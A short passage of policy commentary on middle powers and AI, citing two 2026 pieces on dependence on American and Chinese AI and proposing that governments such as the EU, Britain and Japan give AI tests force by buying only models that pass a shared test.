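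Gideon Rachman's column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) argues that smaller nations are already "dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. The more hopeful *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) accepts that no middle power can match either country on its own, but argues that middle powers together can keep some real choice over technology.

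By acting together, governments could also give tests the enforcement they lack. Those that joined Singapore in the exercise on agents include the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, which are large customers for American AI. If they agreed to buy only models that had passed a shared test, a developer would lose sales by refusing or failing it. Singapore could help write the test, but the pressure on developers would come from the larger governments' purchases.
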